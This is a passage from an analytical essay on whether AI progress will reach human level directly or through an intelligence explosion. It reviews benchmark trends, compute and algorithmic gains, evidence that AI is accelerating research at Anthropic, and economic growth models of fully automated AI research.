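Part of the prediction has come true. Chatbots have become agents that carry out tasks. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, install and test software, and build a website. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists some of the most impressive results from recent systems, though these took a great deal of compute. One run translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Other runs produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

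AI had not become a full researcher by the autumn of 2026, however. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances the work mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Aschenbrenner's date has not passed, so he may still be right.

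### Two measures of general progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale. A statistical model uses all the results together to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

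GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024. It was an early reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, whereas the gain of about 16 points from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months.

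Epoch AI fixes this scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No score on it represents human level, so it measures how far apart AI models are but not how far any of them is from AGI. Because each score is a single total, a model can also gain many points from better mathematics and programming without getting better at learning on the job.

METR's time horizons use a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

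A model with a 12-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish a 12-hour job alone. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also uses the same curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, this 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The tasks also have clear success criteria, and the model can often check its own work. Much professional work offers neither, because part of the job is finding out what a client or manager wants.

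METR now has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, so METR has to guess, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. The time horizons therefore show very fast progress up to the spring of 2026, but not whether it has sped up since.

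### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well an AI learns something new. The AI plays simple turn-based games without instructions, and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The scoring compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number people need, so an AI scores poorly if it tries everything until something works.

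When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a second one. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, passes its moves to the game and determines what record of earlier moves the model gets. The second harness managed this record with features OpenAI had designed for its own model.

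The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models, because ARC Prize runs every company's model in the same standard harness. The 99.9% is still a real result, since customers also use models with software around them. The 37-point difference is an example of unhobbling, because the same model did far better once it had a good way to keep track of what it had already tried.

Even a score of 99.9% wouldn't make the system an AGI, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming otherwise. The games test an important ability that earlier models almost entirely lacked. But each game is a small, self-contained world with a definite goal, and few jobs are like that. Success at one kind of learning may not carry over to another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from experience on a benchmark built around a complex board game. That result predates GPT-6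 Astra, which may do better.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ordinary computer work are good but further from perfect. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These figures are OpenAI's own and come from simulations.

### More compute or better algorithms

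Progress of this kind could come from bigger computers or from better ideas. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because AI researchers can supply ideas but can't quickly supply chips.

Growth in compute is the easier part to measure. According to Genewein and colleagues, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and spending on chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Together, these two trends account for most of the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute used in the largest training runs. People made the decisions and paid for the machines, so this part of the progress clearly came from human-led engineering.

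Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.83 times a year. A later estimate for modern models is about sixfold a year, and others are closer to twofold. Over four years, a gain of 2.1 times a year compounds to 19-fold, while sixfold a year compounds to 1,300-fold.

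In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The measured combined gain was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes the team hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unaccounted for.

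Their explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger models. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, which compares all the pieces with one another at once and is the basis of today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data adds another factor of 3.7.

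The smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. Those two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally. The remaining gap to 22,000 is 6.5-fold, which the team thinks could come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

If this is right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from buying more compute, and the annual rate also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but no improvement appears when it is compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

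This is a reason to expect people with large budgets to reach human-level AI before a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips does. A laboratory that couldn't add computers would miss the gains that appear only at larger scale. It might also miss the right ideas, because an idea that would matter enormously in a huge model can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

But the finding relies on a long extrapolation. The models in these scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, whereas frontier models have many billions, so small errors in the slope would change the final multiple a lot. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out the methods behind reasoning models, which, by another estimate, help as much as ten times more pre-training compute. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute earlier gains largely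 to many small changes that add up. If they are right, automated researchers would have plenty of small improvements to find without waiting for bigger computers.

### Who caused the acceleration of 2024?

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained six points a year.

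AI was writing very little of the code at that time. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025. If AI wrote 4% of a laboratory's code and coding took half of the researchers' time, AI would have saved them at most about 2% of their time, far too little to explain a 90% acceleration. The dates suggest that people drove the acceleration by finding a new way to train models and then spending heavily on it.

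This is not proof, because the code figure comes from one company, whereas the index tracks the best model from any company, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The share of merged code also leaves out other help that researchers could already get from a chatbot, such as explaining a method or finding a bug.

AI also contributed to reasoning models by generating training data. A better model makes better attempts at problems, which provide better data for its own training. Genewein and colleagues consider this a form of recursive improvement and think it is plausibly already happening. Under Ord's broad definition, the acceleration of 2024 can also count as an early form of recursive self-improvement, even though people led the work.

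The date is uncertain as well. The fitted change in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and its date depends on only a few record-setting models. GPT-4 held the top of the index longer than any other model, which makes progress look slow before the change and fast after it.

Evidence from 2026 gives less support to the idea that people still do nearly all the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a second, later acceleration. According to the report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

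*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

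Public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the frontier of Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year, hardly more than its trend of 14. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clearer when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

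We can't answer McCandlish's question from the amount of code that AI writes. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to use Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI helps the company's researchers, but he notes that others at METR disagree with him. One participant in the discussion of his post described a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

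People therefore probably caused most of the 2024 acceleration, and AI may well have caused most of the later one at Anthropic. A doubling is far below the tenfold acceleration Aschenbrenner expected from full automation, and people still direct the research. If human-level AI arrived at this pace, we could still reasonably call that the direct route. But the longer it takes to arrive, the more likely AI is to have done a large share of the remaining work.

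### How long scaling can continue

The supply of text is one limit. In 2024, *Situational Awareness* pointed out that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large copy of the internet contained only about 30 trillion after a simple clean-up. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but the gains disappear after about 16 passes. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

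Developers have partly got around this by training models on problems that software generates and checks, and on the models' own best answers. Genewein and colleagues say that this later stage of training has begun to use as much compute as pre-training, or more. But careless training on a model's own output can make the next model worse, and nobody has shown that checkable problems can replace human text in every field.

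Cost is a harder limit to avoid. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises about a hundredfold in five years. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars was very likely by the end of 2027 and one costing over $100 billion was plausible. A hundredfold rise over the following five years would take the cost of a single cluster into the trillions. Developers would also need matching growth in electricity, chip production and building sites. As clusters get larger, chips spend more of their time moving data and less calculating.

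At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Better chips and algorithms would still increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, compared with about 11-fold now. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, freezing spending would also shrink the efficiency gains, and progress would slow much more than in this calculation.

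None of these limits seems about to stop progress. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, though METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the assessment. Another year of growth may bring another large gain but may not be enough to reach human level in the demanding sense, and the direct route needs growth to continue until AI reaches that level.

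### Scaling without self-improvement

People could also keep scaling after AGI, so AI might not need an intelligence explosion to go far beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Developers could keep scaling compute, models and data, or find a fundamentally new approach. Many AGI systems could work together as an organisation, or AI could improve itself recursively.

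Scaling is separate from recursive improvement on this list. If a company could run millions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person, it would be hard, according to the paper, to argue that the result would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single system were any smarter. The paper identifies the main uncertainty as whether scaling can last long enough. Scaling is also the only one of the four for which forecasters can fit a model to past data, since recursive improvement has no precedent.

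The report starts from AGI, so it is not evidence that scaling will reach it. It also uses a lower standard for AGI, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The four paths can reinforce one another. When people buy more compute, they can also run more AI systems on AI research, so the direct route brings the feedback loop closer even if nobody intends it to.

### Doubts about the current approach

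Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that a system has to learn how the physical world works, which text describes poorly.

Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI, and they expect it to require additions such as the ability to keep learning after training. They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the idea that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity.

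They reply that laboratories have added reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning to pre-training, and may be able to keep extending this approach until it reaches AGI. The abstraction barrier is also more of a problem for superintelligence than for human-level AI, since most skilled people do their jobs with concepts that others invented. Frontier research may be an exception, and if so, AI could reach human level in most professions before it could lead AI research. That would favour the direct route.

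In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. He has long criticised neural networks as unreliable outside the situations they were trained on. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months is evidence against a strong version of that criticism, because the games are meant to be unfamiliar. But Marcus can be right about GPT-6 Astra even if progress continues, and the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons shows that reliability is still a weakness.

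Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has objected more to the timetable than to the approach. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away, partly because models were poor at using computers and lacked continual learning. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after that interview, uses computers much better than the models he was describing. Continual learning remains unsolved, and it matters in nearly every skilled job because people get better at their work by doing it.

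If LeCun is right that human-level AI requires a new idea, people may find it themselves, as they found the Transformer and the methods behind reasoning models. But Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems below the level of AGI may also help to find it. A long delay on the direct route would give those systems more time to become useful researchers, so even if today's methods stall short of human level, that would not count against the feedback-first route.

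## Growth models of fully automated AI research

Researchers have used equations from the economics of innovation to estimate whether progress would keep accelerating or fade if AI could do all the work of AI research. These models assume full automation, so they describe the feedback loop only after the point where the two routes differ. They can't show whether AI below human level could start a loop, but they do show how strong the loop would have to be to cause an explosion.

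### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use this standard equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. Researchers usually measure A by efficiency. For example, if models need a third of the compute they needed a year earlier for the same performance, A has tripled (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). E is the amount of research labour.

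The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

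growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in quality. To keep the growth rate steady, a laboratory has to keep hiring researchers. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have also needed far more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

According to Ord, the economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of model in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Jones suggested that technology keeps improving because it allows the population to grow, and a larger population includes more researchers. This is also a feedback loop, but it is slow because each new researcher has to be born, raised and educated.

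### What full automation changes

Under full automation, better software directly increases the number of researchers, because the researchers are copies of the software. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run a million AI researchers, and one of them finds a way to halve the compute that each copy needs. The same chips can now run two million. E therefore grows in proportion to A, and substituting this into the equation gives:

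growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Put another way, r is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. With an r of 1.5, doubling the input improves software by a factor of about 2.8.

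The step from A to E assumes that AI does every task in AI research. If people still did some of them, doubling the number of automated researchers would not double the total research labour, and the condition on r would no longer be enough. But the equation does not require the automated researchers to be good at any other profession, so it applies whether or not they count as AGI.

The step is also less certain when software becomes more capable, rather than just needing less compute to run, because it then depends on how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". It might be too cautious, since even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

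### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

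The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. After all nine, which take about 17 months, software is 512 times as good as at the start and progress is more than ten times as fast. If the calculation continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into less than two more months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are.

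Suppose instead that β stays at 1.01 but λ is only 0.71, so r is about 0.70. Each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and the first four take 4.5, 5.5, 6.8 and 8.4 months. After 17 months, software has doubled three times instead of nine, and progress has slowed to about half its original pace. Nine doublings take almost nine years, so there is no intelligence explosion even though AI does all the research.

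The ratio of the two exponents determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. This makes the figure of 17 months less certain, because it uses a λ of 1.40, which implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate each exponent well, but they hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. This change is fairly small, so the result depends much more on whether r is above 1.

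### The size of the automated workforce

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives a workforce of about 20 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies now employ. The estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

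This estimate assumes that AI as good as top human researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models. Such AI might cost far more at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which the company needs to serve its customers.

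The 17-month calculation starts at roughly today's pace, as if AI researchers had replaced the human ones without adding to their number. It therefore leaves out the jump in pace that the AI workforce would probably cause on arrival. Eth and Davidson think software's doubling time might fall immediately from about six months to one or two.

The growth equation doesn't help estimate this jump. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, a λ of 1.40 would imply that software doubled every 30 seconds. Even with a λ of 0.5, it would double about every day and a half. Ho and Whitfill explain that the model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists developed the model for inputs and outputs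 that grow by a few percent a year. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that limits parallel work, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

### Estimating r from human research

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so estimates of r are based on data from human research. The basic method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, if software efficiency doubled every eight months and research effort doubled every twelve, r would be about 1.5.

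Ho and Whitfill applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field, and used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of unique authors. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

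The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model) is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so they are consistent with both a rapid explosion and a loop that fades.

Counting papers or authors also misses research that crosses from one field to another. For example, the residual connections in language models owe a lot to computer vision. If effort in the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than in the field itself, the count overstates the growth in total research effort. The true r is then higher than estimated, and it is lower if effort in those fields grew faster. The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field. They had to assume that progress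 was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

The growth of compute over the same years is a more serious problem. Researchers had more chips every year to test their ideas on, and some of their improvements only help in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. The estimates attribute all of this progress to research. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips by definition stays roughly fixed, so the same amount of research would probably achieve less. This bias makes r look too high, but the estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which makes r look too low.

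Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that counts compute as an input, using data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending. Total research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software improved, so r is about 0.96. This method also leaves out the outside research that OpenAI benefits from.

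If the stock of chips is fixed, only the labour part of that input can grow. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this divides their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. The correction depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four laboratories.

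### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson argue that software alone could well be enough for an intelligence explosion. They illustrate the feedback with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs only half as much compute, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four copies then running need four and a half months. Progress slows in this example because the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

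If the second doubling takes only three papers, two copies finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. Research gets harder in both versions. The workforce doubles each time, so the outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster or slower than that.

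Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r on several fields. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning problems) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, because their efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of people working on them grew by about 7%. Eth and Davidson warn that this figure is especially unreliable.

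They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Improvements after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two, which gives an estimate of roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would be fixed, whereas past researchers had more compute every year. Each adjustment is a judgement that could move r from one side of 1 to the other. The argument makes a software intelligence explosion plausible, but not much more likely than not.

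Software could improve rapidly for a year even if the feedback loop eventually fades. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation begins, it would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before slowing further. They compare this very roughly to the current annual rate of progress from software and hardware combined. However, this progress would start from systems that can already do all AI research.

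They also point out that r has to reach zero at the physical limits of software, so an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, while much of the possible improvement remains. This makes an explosion more likely on the feedback-first route, but only if AI can do all of the research before it reaches human level at other tasks.

### The slower loops through chips

If software alone isn't enough, AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research and design work of chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories.

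| Loop | Main delay in each round | Rough chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Rough room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

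The authors put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% when chip production is included. These estimates assume that the loop is fully automated and that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. The authors are more confident about hardware because each doubling of research effort has historically brought about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Chip production may need even less innovation to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so any further gain from better robot technology makes growth accelerate.

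The figures for how much improvement is possible are guesses. For software, the authors compare the compute that might be needed to train the first AI as good as top human experts with a much lower estimate of the computation a person uses in learning. They then add a larger and very uncertain allowance for exceeding the human brain's efficiency.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to start in the order shown in the table. Software research is digital and leaves records that AI companies can train on. Chip research relies on specialist knowledge that workers pass on to apprentices, and testing a new design often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also depends on robots, which have advanced relatively slowly. AI could therefore cause a short burst of software progress, followed years later by a larger explosion driven by chips.

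This order affects whether an explosion can start before human-level AI, because only the software loop could run on a system skilled mainly at AI research. The chip loops require AI to master many other kinds of expert work, so AI is likely to be much closer to human level by the time they are fully automated. If the software loop is too weak by itself, the direct route becomes more likely.

### Faster than exponential growth

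Whenever r is above 1, the standard model predicts infinite progress by a particular date. Ord shows that this prediction follows from the model's mathematical form, and that progress can accelerate without becoming infinite. He writes the equation for full automation as dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant and the exponent p equals 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is different from the ratio λ/β. Each is above 1 whenever the other is, and in Chan and colleagues' example both happen to be about 1.39. But if λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.4 and p would be 1.2.

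If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, meaning that software improves by the same percentage every year. If p is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Other equations give results between these two. If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it eventually outpaces any exponential but is still finite on every future date. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

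That would be a narrow special case if AI improved continuously, but real systems improve in steps. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one turn of the feedback loop takes. If it can never fall below a week, for example, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so the total over that period is also finite, however large the individual improvements are.

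For growth to reach infinity in a finite period, generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that period. For example, if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total has no limit, so there is no singularity. When generation times shrink fast enough, even a fixed improvement in each generation adds up to infinity.

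The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple model in 1985. Suppose AIs do the research to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years their speed would be infinite. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of improving chips and the time it takes to make them.

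Chan and colleagues' worked example sets no minimum time for developing each new generation of AI. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months. A laboratory that needed three months per generation could keep up that pace only if each new system were more than 50 times as good as the last.

Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. It could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Both are reasonable ways to shorten the time between generations of AI, but they don't show that this time can keep shrinking indefinitely.

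Ord doubts that they can. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but repeating this without changing the model would probably soon stop helping. He expects progress to accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, then to continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time can't fall much further. Eventually it would level off as AI approached some limit.

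But an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite progress. If research settled at ten times its human-led pace, it would still produce a decade's worth of advances every year. Ord's correction matters more for forecasting. Suppose a measure of AI progress grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Progress would be speeding up, but it would never reach a singularity if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Ord therefore recommends that laboratories track their generation times, and suggests that governments might require them to report these.

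### What the models measure

Most of these models use A to measure efficiency, not intelligence. Ord says they describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips can run more and more copies of equally capable systems. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord thinks efficiency still gives a rough lower limit on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

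Measuring intelligence directly is harder because nobody agrees on a scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo rating, which is based on game results. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI progress is faster than exponential can therefore be true on one scale and false on another. The choice of scale matters less to whether progress reaches a singularity, because if a number grows without limit, its logarithm does too.

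Some measures can go to infinity without AI becoming infinitely capable. For example, the average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Similarly, an AI system with an infinite METR time horizon could complete the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly at any length, but it might still be unable to learn on the job.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a model that separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. In this model, an explosion requires the returns to both to be above 1, so even very strong gains in one cannot make up for weak gains in the other. If the model is right, estimates of r based only on efficiency cannot show that an explosion would happen.

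AI could go through an explosion in efficiency and still fall short of human level. Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks without checkable answers, in which case even unlimited effective compute would not produce a system that matched people at everything. But choosing research directions is one of those tasks, so the same weakness could prevent AI research from being fully automated in the first place.

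## How much of AI research must be automated before progress accelerates by itself

The growth models that require r to be above 1 assume that AI already does all the research. Before that point, people still do part of it, and their part may slow down the rest. If progress can accelerate by itself despite this, an intelligence explosion could begin while AI still needs human colleagues. Otherwise, it can't begin until AI can do nearly everything that AI researchers do.

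### What the remaining human work costs

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 50 times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6, but the team still needs 20 days for the rest. The project now takes 21.6 days, so it goes about 4.6 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work m times as fast, the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

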